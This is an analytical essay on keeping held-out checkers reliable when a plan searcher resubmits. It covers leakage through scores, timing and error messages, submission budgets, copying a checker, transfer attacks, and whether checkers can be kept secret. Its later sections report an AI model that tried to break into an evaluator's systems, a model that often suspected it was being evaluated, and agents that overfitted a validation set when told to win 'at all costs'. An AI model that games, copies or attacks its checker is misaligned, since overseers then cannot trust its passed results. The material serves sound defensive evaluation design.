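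In competitions, entrants can keep testing after a success, and each score they receive can leak information about the held-out data. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to limit this leak. It is a scoreboard that releases a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that tries one feature after another, keeps whichever caused the latest jump in the score, and builds on it in the next attempt. In a test on shuffled data, where no real relationship existed, all ten features that the attack selected matched the hidden answers only by chance.

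The stopping rule has to apply to the searcher, not just to an account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a participant with unlimited accounts can defeat the Ladder by using a new one for each submission. A search program that can restart under another name could likewise defeat a checker that stops answering each user after one acceptance.

The fallback can also give the searcher the accepted plan it lacks. If the fallback is last month's plan and runs only after passing the same checker, a searcher that sees it running knows it passed. The operator can avoid this by testing the fallback with a different checker, or by ending the search once the fallback is running.

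### Leaks around the verdict

A checker that replies with a single word can still leak information through its response time. Suppose it runs 500 scenarios in a fixed order, takes one second for each and stops at the first failure. If a rejection arrives after 212 seconds, the searcher can infer that the plan failed scenario 212. This can give the searcher up to 9 bits of information beyond the verdict. The remedy is to run every scenario every time and release all verdicts at a fixed hour.

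Error messages also leak information. The programming judge in *Beyond the Verdict* returns the compiler's full output when a program doesn't compile. This helps an honest programmer, but a held-out checker that reports why it crashed on a plan would reveal how it works. A separate program can check a plan's format before the checker runs, and any later failure can count as a plain rejection.

People are harder to control. An engineer who has seen why a plan failed may start the next search from a different point, drop a sensor or give the search more time, without passing on any information about the result. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, lists decisions an analyst makes partway through the process among the ways people reuse held-out data.

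Some ways of looking at the results introduce more bias than others. Russo and Zou compare an analyst who looks at the average activity of all genes with one who picks the single gene that best matches the outcome, and expect the first to introduce much less bias. Similarly, an engineer who knows only that a plan failed introduces less bias than one who has watched the simulation. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, summarizes research showing that limiting the information from earlier stages limits the bias in later ones. This argument applies whether the information passes through a computer or a conversation.

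The safest arrangement is to separate the people who see the results from those who run the search. Another option is to ask the searcher for a ranked list of plans before the checker judges any of them. The operator then goes down the list until one passes, so no rejection can influence a later plan. Nakkiran and Błasiok discuss a similar procedure for hypotheses but consider it impractical when each hypothesis takes a lot of work to produce, since much of that work may turn out to be unnecessary.

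### Repairing the search model

A rejected plan can be used to correct the search model. For example, if the checker has found that wheels slip on wet grass, the search model can be changed to include this. The correction removes an error that would otherwise spoil later plans, so the searcher is likely to submit more good ones. But it also turns the checker's knowledge into training data, so the errors that remain in the search model are increasingly ones the checker can't detect.

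Suppose the search model has ten errors that a plan could exploit, and the checker catches eight of them. After enough rejections, the operator has repaired those eight. The checker now passes every remaining exploit, so its false acceptance rate has risen from 20% to 100%. Whether the operator is better off depends on how hard the searcher looks for exploits. The table assumes 100 submissions and a checker that passes every good plan. In the ordinary search, each error spoils 5% of the plans. The relentless search always finds an exploit if there is one, and is equally likely to use any of the remaining errors.

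| | Bad plans submitted | Bad plans accepted | Good plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, before repair | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Ordinary search, after repair | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Relentless search, before repair | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Relentless search, after repair | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Repair is worthwhile for the ordinary search. The same number of bad plans get through, but the share of accepted plans that are bad falls from 17% to 10%. Repair is very harmful for the relentless search, because the checker had been stopping 80 bad plans and now stops none. Most real searches presumably fall between these two, and they become more like the relentless search as they get more computing time.

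A repaired search model therefore needs a new checker. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division in its competition, with one set of 120 hidden tasks for the scores that teams see during the competition and another 120 for the final ranking. Teams can learn from the first set without affecting the second. This requires twice as much hidden material, which is very expensive if each item is a crash test or a laboratory experiment.

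A searcher can get much of the feedback it needs from outside the checker. Each ARC puzzle comes with a few worked examples. Some of the programs that Chollet and colleagues describe test their candidate solutions on these examples and revise the solutions until they fit every example, without using the hidden answer.

If the checker is a real-world test, the operator can use the results to repair the search model, then get new evidence by repeating the test under new conditions. A held-out model provides no new evidence until someone rebuilds it with fresh data. But once it has accepted a plan and been retired, it no longer needs to be kept from the searcher, and everything it contains can go into the next search model.

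## How many resubmissions a check survives

After a rejection, the searcher will usually try to submit another plan. Whether the operator can safely allow this depends on why the checker might pass a bad plan. The plan may pass by luck, because the checker tries it on a limited number of scenarios and it may fail only in others. Or the checker's model may be wrong, in which case the plan would pass however many scenarios the checker ran. Luck is surprisingly easy to control, even over millions of submissions, but an error in the model can use up a sensible risk budget after two submissions.

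### Reusing one sample of scenarios

Suppose the checker holds a fixed, secret sample of scenarios and runs every plan on all of them. A plan is bad if it would fail in more than 1% of the scenarios that the checker could have drawn. Let p be the highest chance that any particular bad plan passes, if the searcher wrote it without knowing anything about the sample.

Nakkiran and Błasiok call their version of this check the Generic Holdout. The searcher sees only verdicts, makes at most s submissions and stops for good after k acceptances. They prove that

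P(at least one false acceptance) ≤ sᵏp

The proof counts the plans that the searcher could submit. Once everything the searcher brings with it is fixed, including its data and random numbers, its next plan depends only on the verdicts so far. If k = 1, the search ends at the first acceptance, so the searcher submits another plan only if all the earlier ones were rejected. That leaves one possible first plan, one possible second plan and so on, up to s plans in all. The searcher could have written the whole list in advance by pretending that each plan had failed. Each bad plan on the list passes with probability at most p, so the chance that at least one of them passes is at most sp. This bound holds for every choice of data and random numbers, so it also holds overall.

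So adapting to rejections costs nothing extra. The limit is the one that statisticians use for a list fixed in advance, the Bonferroni correction.

If k = 2, one earlier plan may have passed, and the searcher can react differently depending on which one. Submission i can then follow i different histories, with either no acceptance or one acceptance in any of the i − 1 earlier places. Adding these up gives s(s + 1)/2 possible plans, which is at most s². For larger k, the same counting gives at most sᵏ.

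If a check uses 2,000 scenarios and allows no failures, a plan that fails in 1% of scenarios passes with a probability of 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.9 in a billion. Worse plans are even less likely to pass. An operator who tolerates a total risk of 1% can therefore allow about 5.4 million submissions.

| The searcher stops after | Submissions allowed at 1% total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 acceptance | 5.4 million |
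| 2 acceptances | 2,300 |
| 3 acceptances | 175 |

The sample can also be much smaller if the searcher needs fewer tries. If submissions stop at the first acceptance, the check needs 459 scenarios for one submission and 1,146 for a thousand, and each further tenfold increase in submissions adds about 229 scenarios.

The no-failures rule can reject good plans. A plan that fails only once in 1,000 scenarios has about a 14% chance of passing all 2,000, and resubmitting it won't help because the scenarios are the same.

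### Accepting more than one plan

Many operators won't want to stop at the first acceptance, because they hope to keep improving on it. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a procedure called REUSE for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that do well on a fixed test. The system sees only verdicts. REUSE divides the total risk α among all the histories that could occur, so a single comparison in round t, after j earlier acceptances, gets

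α / [t(t + 1) × (j + 1)(j + 2) × C(t − 1, j) × Kʲ⁺¹]

Here K is the number of candidates in each round, and C(t − 1, j) is the number of ways to place j acceptances among the t − 1 earlier rounds. The first two factors keep the total within α even if the process never ends.

The required improvement therefore grows as the search goes on, and it grows faster with each acceptance. With eight candidates per round and a total risk of 5%, an improvement in round 100 has to be about 1.7 times as large after five acceptances as after none for the test to detect it reliably. Sun and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable for a class of rules with a pass mark.

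The extra histories often widen the margin of error less than their number suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) use the same kind of counting for a search where the only feedback is whether each model beats the best so far. With 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, but on a test set of 5,000 examples the guaranteed margin of error only about doubles, from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

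The same argument applies when the checker accepts nearly everything. The operator can then allow any number of acceptances and stop after k rejections, with the same limit. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest that journals could use a secret holdout like this to test papers that have already passed review, and retire it once it has caught several false findings.

### What scores cost

If the checker returns scores, there are far too many possible histories for this counting to work. The scientist who combined 1,000 worthless measurements into a convincing result needed only 1,001 submissions.

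How the number of safe submissions grows with the sample size n depends on the reply:

| What the searcher sees | Growth in safe submissions |
|---|---|
| Exact scores | Roughly in proportion to n |
| Scores with added random noise | Roughly in proportion to n² |
| Verdicts only, with a stop after k acceptances | Exponential in n/k |

In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues explain that noise helps because it hides the quirks of individual records while barely changing the averages, so the searcher has less to overfit. They also point out that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method can correctly answer many more than n² arbitrary questions when each may depend on the earlier answers.

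Their reusable holdout gets around this limit by revealing less about the holdout. The analyst has full access to a training set and asks, for example, how accurate a model is. The algorithm compares the answer on the training set with the answer on the holdout. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training-set answer, which reveals only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The analyst can then ask a number of questions exponential in n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them produce large disagreements.

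Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout records with random labels, where no model can be right more than 50% of the time. Using the holdout in the ordinary way to help choose 500 variables gave an apparent accuracy of over 63% on both sets, an error that the reusable holdout prevented.

For a plan search, the search model would replace the training set. A hard search produces many exploits for which the search model and the held-out model give different results, so it would use up the budget quickly. Nakkiran and Błasiok raise the same objection about analysts who propose many bad hypotheses. The reusable holdout suits a searcher that is usually right, but the operator is most worried about searchers that aren't.

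Simpler measures can also stop an attack on scores. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) gave an attacker 8,000 scores from a hidden set of 200 items. The attacker overfitted the set in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores, releasing only clear improvements, or scoring each attempt on a fresh subsample stopped the attack every time. Using at least 3,200 items also stopped it every time, even with exact scores.

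### Fresh scenarios for every attempt

If new scenarios are easy to obtain, the operator can draw a new sample for each plan. Control engineers do this when they test a controller against random variations in the machine it will run. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, call the procedure sequential probabilistic validation. In its strictest form, attempt number k has to pass every one of

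M(k) = (1/η) ln(π²k²/(6δ))

new scenarios, where η is the tolerated failure rate and δ is the total risk over all attempts. (The k here counts attempts, not acceptances.)

A plan that fails more often than η passes M scenarios with probability below e^(−ηM). With M(k) scenarios, this bound is 6δ/(π²k²). The sum of 1/k² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, so the risks add up to at most δ, even if the attempts never end.

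| Attempt | New scenarios needed for η = δ = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 511 |
| 10 | 971 |
| 1,000 | 1,892 |

The checker no longer has to hide the old scenarios, because it will never use them again. It can give the searcher the scenarios on which a plan failed, and the algorithms Alamo and colleagues describe use these to correct the next design. The number of acceptances doesn't matter either.

The drawback is that 1,000 attempts use about 1.7 million different scenarios, compared with 1,146 for a reused sample. This makes little difference in a simulator, because 1,000 attempts on a reused sample would still take 1.1 million runs. If each scenario is a real recording, needing so many probably rules the method out.

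An operator who sets a maximum number of attempts in advance can spread the risk more evenly. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for this. With a maximum of 1,000 attempts and the same 1% settings, it requires 1,157 scenarios for the first attempt and 1,225 for the 999th. Alamo's formula requires fewer scenarios for early attempts but many more for later ones.

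Allowing no failures can make the search hopeless. In an example from Alamo and colleagues, the operator tolerates a failure rate of 10%, and the best possible design fails 7.4% of the time. By their formula, the no-failure rule has about a 98% chance of rejecting every design in a million attempts, however the searcher chooses them. This is because the samples keep growing, and even the best design is almost certain to fail at least once in each.

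The remedy is to allow a few failures and draw more scenarios. If the plan may fail m times, the formula becomes

M(k) = (1/η) [m + L + √(2mL)], where L = ln(π²k²/(6δ))

Allowing five failures at the first attempt raises the sample from 511 scenarios to 1,725 and keeps the same limit on false acceptances. A plan that fails in one of every 1,000 scenarios then passes about 99% of the time instead of 60%.

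### How reused tests have held up

These guarantees cover the worst case, and ordinary reuse has done less damage than the theory allows. Bertran and colleagues summarize two studies from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

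Both studies looked mainly at human researchers. Bertran and colleagues studied the same question with AI agents that ran Claude Opus and developed models for eight tasks, from classifying images to predicting text. The agents tried each task as many as several hundred times and saw their exact scores on a validation set. Their results on a separate set, which they never saw, stayed close to those scores on all eight.

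The researchers then replaced the scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent had beaten its previous best. The agents did as well or slightly better. Withholding scores may therefore hinder an honest searcher very little, which is a good reason to withhold them even when the danger seems remote.

Bertran and colleagues think reuse does so little harm because successful strategies are simple. They had a language model compress each strategy into at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), then gave this description to a fresh agent with no access to the validation set. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't contain much about the chance features of a particular test set.

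The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs. In 38 of the 102 cases examined, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Fresh agents with 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce any of these 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

An operator could test an accepted plan the same way, by asking a searcher that has never received a verdict to rebuild it from a short description. If the new version fails, the original may have depended on details of the checker. The test would not expose an error in the checker that is simple to describe, such as a floor with too much grip.

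Sun and colleagues found more problems in a setting closer to repeated plan approval. A language model proposed changes to a program that predicts forest types over 200 rounds, and several selection methods used the same test examples to decide which changes to keep. Across 30 runs with 2,000 test examples, the method with the most mistakes accepted 89 changes that did not improve the program on separate data, or 20.7% of all the changes it accepted. REUSE accepted about 270 changes across two test set sizes, and none was a false improvement.

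The false improvements did little harm to the final programs. Taking the best-scoring change in each round raised accuracy by 7.04 percentage points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. This is reassuring if only the final result matters, but much less so if each accepted plan goes straight into use.

A simpler method that divided the risk evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons also made no false acceptances, although its guarantee doesn't cover adaptive reuse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that REUSE's more careful counting was necessary. But with 2,000 examples, the simpler method improved accuracy by only 2.35 points, probably in part because, unlike REUSE, it didn't allocate more of the risk to the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find.

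The old evidence may also not apply to checkers that report on several qualities at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards on which users can weight the criteria as they like. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria grows with that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, which is much faster. More criteria give a submission more ways to be the best at something, and each new record reveals a little more about the test set.

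Allouah and Duchi attacked four collections of language-model tests by submitting thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models should answer each question, then combining the rules that seemed to work. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the combined rule ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials on average. This rose to 95.2% when the attacker saw results by task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development. Still, a plan checker that reports speed, energy use and safety separately is easier to exploit through repeated submissions than one that combines them into a single verdict.

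### When the checker itself is wrong

None of these limits covers errors in the model that produces the scenarios. If a held-out model wrongly predicts that a particular 5% of bad plans will never fail, those plans always pass, whether the scenarios are fresh or reused.

If the searcher submits n bad plans, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 51% after 14 plans. The same checker could have 2,000 scenarios and a proof that luck won't matter for 5.4 million submissions.

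Shared errors make this worse. If they raise the checker's false acceptance rate to 34%, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, the checker will more likely than not accept at least one of two bad plans.

A searcher that learns from rejections can also succeed sooner than one that guesses at random. Suppose the checker misses one of 20 types of exploit, and the searcher doesn't know which. If it picks a type at random each time, it needs 14 submissions for an even chance of success. If it crosses off each type the checker rejects, it needs only 10, and it is certain to succeed by the 20th.

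The counting argument from the Generic Holdout still gives a limit here. If the searcher sees only verdicts and stops at the first acceptance, it could have listed its submissions in advance. If each bad plan on that list has at most a 5% chance of fooling the checker, the chance that any of s submissions fools it is at most 5% × s. The searcher that crosses off types reaches this limit exactly.

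That chance must be the chance before the searcher has seen any verdicts, given everything it already knows about the checker. Seeing scores or failed scenarios from the held-out model can raise it quickly. If the old scenarios are released and replaced with fresh ones, a plan is no more likely to pass by luck, but the searcher still learns from each failed scenario how the model behaves.

### What earlier rejections reveal about the searcher

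Rejections are also evidence about the searcher. In *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay on saving a test for the end, MacDermott assumes that every training idea has an independent chance of working, so a pass is as strong evidence on the tenth try as on the first.

A commenter on the essay objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. The commenter saw a decent chance that alignment is easy and many of the ideas work, and a decent chance that it is hard and almost none do, so a run of failures would be evidence that alignment is hard. A reply conceded the point but argued that testing would still help if alignment is easy, since some ideas would fail even then.

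The effect can be large. Suppose a search method either produces good plans half the time or never does, and the operator considers the two possibilities equally likely beforehand. The test passes 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones, so plans from a working method pass half the time and plans from a useless one pass 10% of the time.

On the first submission, the chance that a plan is good and passes is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 22.5%. The chance that it is bad and passes is 7.5%, with 2.5% coming from the working method and 5% from the useless one. So a plan that passes the first time has a 75% chance of being good.

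The probability of five rejections in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if the method works, and 0.9⁵, or about 59%, if it doesn't. After five rejections, the operator should be about 95% sure that the method is useless. If the sixth plan passes, the result is most likely a false positive.

| Rejections before the pass | Probability that the method is useless, before the pass | Probability that the accepted plan is good |
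|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 64% | 66% |
| 2 | 76% | 55% |
| 3 | 85% | 42% |
| 5 | 95% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 1% |

The test is as accurate in the last row as in the first, nothing has leaked, and the searcher has learned nothing from the rejections. The plan that passes looks worse only because of the track record of the method that produced it.

How quickly confidence falls depends on the starting assumptions. If the operator knows from earlier projects that the method produces good plans 10% of the time, nine rejections in a row are unremarkable, and a pass on the tenth try is as strong evidence as a pass on the first. The danger is greatest with a new search method, because nobody knows yet whether it works.

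### Setting a budget and retiring the checker

An operator can turn these calculations into a limit on submissions:

1. Use enough scenarios to make luck negligible. With verdicts only and a stop at the first acceptance, 2,000 is plenty for any budget that the next two steps are likely to allow.
2. Estimate the checker's false acceptance rate on bad plans that a search selected, and divide the tolerated total risk by it. If the operator tolerates a 10% risk and the checker passes 5% of such plans, the budget is two submissions.
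3. Work out how many rejections would make a later pass unconvincing. An operator who wants accepted plans to be more likely good than bad could allow three submissions in the example above, because a pass after three rejections means only 42%.
4. Take the smaller number and write it down before the first submission. Retire the checker when it accepts a plan or when the budget runs out, and immediately if anything beyond the verdicts leaks.

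The second step depends on the checker's false acceptance rate, which is hard to measure. If a checker passes 2 of 50 bad plans, the best estimate is 4%, which allows two submissions. But the 95% upper limit is about 12%, and at that rate even one submission would exceed the tolerated risk. Allowing more submissions requires a more accurate checker, and confirming that accuracy requires testing it on far more bad plans. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the same operator could allow ten submissions.

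The budget should cover the whole search effort, because a searcher could otherwise get a new one by changing its name or splitting the project in two. It should also cover any replacement checkers. Fourteen different checkers that each pass 5% of bad plans, used once each, give the same 51% chance of a false acceptance as one checker used 14 times. Replacing a checker removes the advantage of whatever the searcher had learned about the old one, but the risk from the earlier submissions remains.

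The record of rejections also carries over, because it is evidence about the searcher. Replacing the checker after five failures doesn't make the sixth plan any more likely to be good. A real change to the search method might, such as correcting the error that spoiled the earlier plans. Rewording the task or changing the random seed probably won't, so the old rejections should still count.

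## Whether the checker can be kept secret

Every submission budget depends on the searcher being unable to predict what the checker will accept. If the searcher could predict this, it would need only one submission. Cryptographers have long argued about whether to rely on an opponent's ignorance, and they usually conclude that one should rely on it as little as possible.

### What Kerckhoffs asked for

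That answer goes back to *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on army ciphers that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in January 1883. It lists six requirements for a good cipher system. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like.

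Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, dictionaries and machines that a cipher needs, not the key. He argued that even if nobody is a traitor, a system that many people carry is at risk in every battle that any of them fights. He mentioned a Spaniard who stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, concludes from Kerckhoffs' second and third requirements that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget the part about replacement. Kerckhoffs considered it essential to be able to change the key, but warned against counting on this during a long campaign.

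Kerckhoffs's requirements were for a permanent system shared by many commanders. He thought many ingenious schemes would do for a brief exchange of letters between a few people. A checker that a small team builds, uses on one project and then retires is closer to the brief exchange, since it has to stay secret only until the last verdict. A checker that a company uses on every plan for years is much closer to the army's code dictionary, which Kerckhoffs wanted to abolish.

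### A model makes a poor key

A held-out world model does badly on all the qualities that make a key worth relying on.

| Quality of a good key | Random 128-bit key | Held-out world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | One of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely values | Resembles other good models of the same world |
| Small enough to guard | 16 bytes | A large file, its training data and the memories of its builders |
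| Cheap to replace | A fraction of a second | New data, new training and new measurements of its error rates |
| Replaceable as soon as it leaks | Yes, once the owner notices | Only if a spare is ready |

The first row matters most. Knowing about the world doesn't help anyone guess a random key, but a checker has to resemble the world to be useful, so the searcher can learn about the checker by studying the world.

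The correct parts of the checker don't need to be secret, because a searcher can only use them to make better plans. The operator has to hide the checker's errors, which are rarely random. They come from sparse data, wrong constants and missing effects. An attacker who learns 28 bits of a 128-bit key still has 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities to try, but if a searcher learns only that the checker's recordings all come from dry roads, that is enough to direct its search for errors.

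That also makes the checker hard to guard. The model file is easy enough to secure, since 100 million adjustable numbers at two bytes each take up 200 megabytes. But the operator also has to protect the recordings and the simulator settings, and keep the engineers from revealing details in conversation.

Replacing a checker properly requires training it on data from a new source, then testing it on hundreds of bad plans found by a search. Retraining the old model with another random seed is quicker, but old exploits may still work. Kerckhoffs described the same problem with ciphers, where an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message that uses the same key.

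The operator also has to detect the leak. A thief who copies a file may leave a trace in an access log, but a searcher that works out the checker's errors from its own data leaves no such trace.

### Copying the checker without stealing it

A searcher with data similar to the checker's can build a copy of the checker, and the copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose again that every plan is worthless, each score is pure error with a standard deviation of 1, and the pass mark is 2. The searcher scores the plans with its copy and submits the one with the highest score.

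Let ρ be the correlation between the copy's errors and the checker's. If the copy overrates the winning plan by M, the checker overrates it by ρM on average, with a remaining standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). For the best of 1,000 plans, M averages 3.2, and for the best of a million, it averages 4.9. The chance that the worthless plan passes is then roughly:

| Correlation ρ between the copy's errors and the checker's | Best of 1,000 plans | Best of a million plans |
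|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 82% | More than 99% |

Unlike a key, a checker doesn't have to be copied exactly for the copy to be useful. A searcher with a mediocre copy can make up for its faults by searching longer. If the copy's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the checker's, searching a million plans instead of a thousand doubles the chance of passing. Limiting submissions doesn't help, because the searcher queries only its own copy and submits one plan.

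A more careful searcher could build ten different but plausible copies of the checker and look for a plan that all ten rate highly. ME-TRPO uses a similar method, training its policies on several networks, but does so to avoid exploits. An operator therefore can't tell from the method alone whether a searcher is trying to avoid exploits or to find one that works on every model.

### Attacks on models that the attacker never saw

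Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested transfer attacks on image classifiers. In a transfer attack, the attacker changes an image too slightly for people to notice, but enough to fool a substitute model, and then submits it to the real target. The attacker needs no earlier access to the target or answers from it, only a substitute, which is usually trained on the same data as the target. That data is often public.

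The researchers chose transfer attacks because the usual protections don't stop them. Keeping a model secret prevents attacks that need its parameters, and limiting queries hinders attacks that learn from its answers. A transfer attack needs neither the parameters nor the answers, and it can succeed on the first attempt.

The study covers nine attacks and 181 classifiers, 18 of which served as substitutes and the rest as targets. The classifiers sort images from the collections CIFAR-10 (10 categories) and ImageNet (1,000 categories). Some are "defended", meaning their developers tried to make them resist such attacks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost, averaged over the nine attacks.

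| Images | Target | Loss with an undefended substitute | Loss with a defended substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 33.2 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet | Defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Attackers did better on average when their substitute model matched the target in whether it was defended. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, switching to a defended substitute roughly tripled the loss, and with an attack called VNI-FGSM the loss rose from 3.4 points to as much as 17.2. The substitute didn't need the same defence as the target, and the strength of its defence made little difference. Just knowing whether the target is defended therefore helps an attacker, which is a reason to keep that secret.

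### How much hiding the defence is worth

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate the value of hiding this choice. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target's error rates under attack are:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to announce which model they chose should pick the defended one. The attacker then uses a defended substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%.

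If the choice stays hidden, the defender can do slightly better by using the undefended model 21.5% of the time. An attacker with an undefended substitute then causes an average error rate of 0.215 × 58.16% + 0.785 × 30.01%, or about 36.07%. A defended substitute gives the same result, so the attacker can't gain by switching. Hiding the choice lowers the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

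Announcing the choice hurt the defender by 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the announcement hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can damage security, even when it reveals only that a defence exists. Their calculation supports this, but the effect is small because a sensible attacker will already assume that the target is probably defended. The defender could even publish the 21.5% without losing anything, as long as each random choice stayed secret.

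The same data give a much stronger reason not to rely on secrecy. Undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers labelled 94% of images correctly before they were attacked. An attacker with no access to them, using an undefended substitute model, reduced their accuracy to about 23% with an average attack and to less than 2% with the best one. Defending the classifiers helped far more than hiding them. It cut the average loss of accuracy from 71 percentage points to 8, even when the attacker used a defended substitute.

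The results may not carry over exactly to world models. The substitute and target models were trained on the same image collections, which makes the targets easy to copy. A checker built on physical equations, or on recordings from another site, should be harder to imitate. But the attackers could make only tiny changes to an image, while a searcher can usually change its plan freely.

Attacks like these also seem to be less common in practice than in research. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that people who attack deployed systems mostly use guesswork and simple tricks. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model made a decision about them, or when. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that no system is foolproof and that the purpose of a defence is to make attacks more expensive.

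By that standard, secrecy may be quite useful against a spammer, who would have to build a substitute model from scratch. It adds much less work for a plan searcher, which already has a world model and often a lot of computing power. Some searchers, such as BindCraft, compute gradients for every design anyway.

### What secrecy costs

Most security researchers now favour openness. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that relying mainly on secrecy is risky and can give a system's owners a false sense of security, though they agree that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack.

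One problem with keeping the checker secret is that its flaws go unreviewed. Hall and colleagues point out that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack on it, and hiding the system doesn't stop a determined attacker from finding the flaw. When the US standards agency NIST runs competitions to choose new cryptographic methods, it requires entrants to publish their full designs so that outside researchers can try to break them. Companies then use the winning methods even in products whose other details are secret.

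Hall and colleagues also describe how organizations published anonymized records, believing that removing people's names protected them. Researchers then persuaded organizations to take the risk seriously by identifying people in data from AOL and Netflix. A secret checker with a wrong value for friction could similarly stay in use for years if only the three people who built it are allowed to examine it.

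Secrecy also keeps outsiders from verifying the check. A customer who hears that a delivery robot's route passed a secret test can't tell whether the checker exists, whether it is any good, whether it was built from the same data as the search model, or whether the route passed on the first submission or the fortieth.

An independent reviewer can reduce this second problem by examining the checker under a confidentiality agreement and publishing its false acceptance rate. The operator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the checker before the search starts. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After retiring the checker, the operator releases the file so that anyone can confirm it matches the hash. But the release also helps searchers predict the next checker, especially if the same team builds it from similar data.

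Hall and colleagues concede that revealing how an AI system measures success can make the measure easier to game, and that computer security has no good parallel for this. Unlike a good cipher, a world model becomes weaker when its design is revealed, because it always contains some errors and a searcher that can read it can look for them directly.

So the case for publishing a checker depends on whether reviewers can find its errors and engineers can fix them before a searcher exploits them. That seems plausible for a few hundred lines of physical equations, but much less so for a neural network with 100 million adjustable numbers. Publication also helps only if someone reviews the checker, a condition Hall and colleagues mention for open-source software.

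### Honest searchers and searchers that are trying to pass

How well the checker must be kept secret depends on whether the searcher tries to predict its verdict. An honest searcher doesn't, and just looks for a plan that scores well in the search model. Secrecy then only has to prevent accidental overfitting, so it's enough to keep the checker's data and results away from the people and programs that run the search. Kerckhoffs's principle hardly applies in this case, because no one is trying to defeat the check.

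Other searchers choose plans because they expect them to pass, even without any ill will. A contractor who gets paid on approval has a reason to do this, and an AI agent may do it because of its instructions. An agent told to "find a route that the checker will approve" instead of "find a fast, safe route" has a reason to build a copy of the checker.

A searcher may also try to pass by attacking the checker itself. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The AI model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert, and no information leaked.

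A policy may also behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

The arguments for and against secrecy therefore rest on different assumptions:

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
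| Secrecy prevents accidental overfitting | The searcher isn't trying to predict the verdict, and nothing from the checker reaches the search |
| Secrecy stops a searcher that is trying to pass | The searcher can neither steal the checker nor build a good copy |
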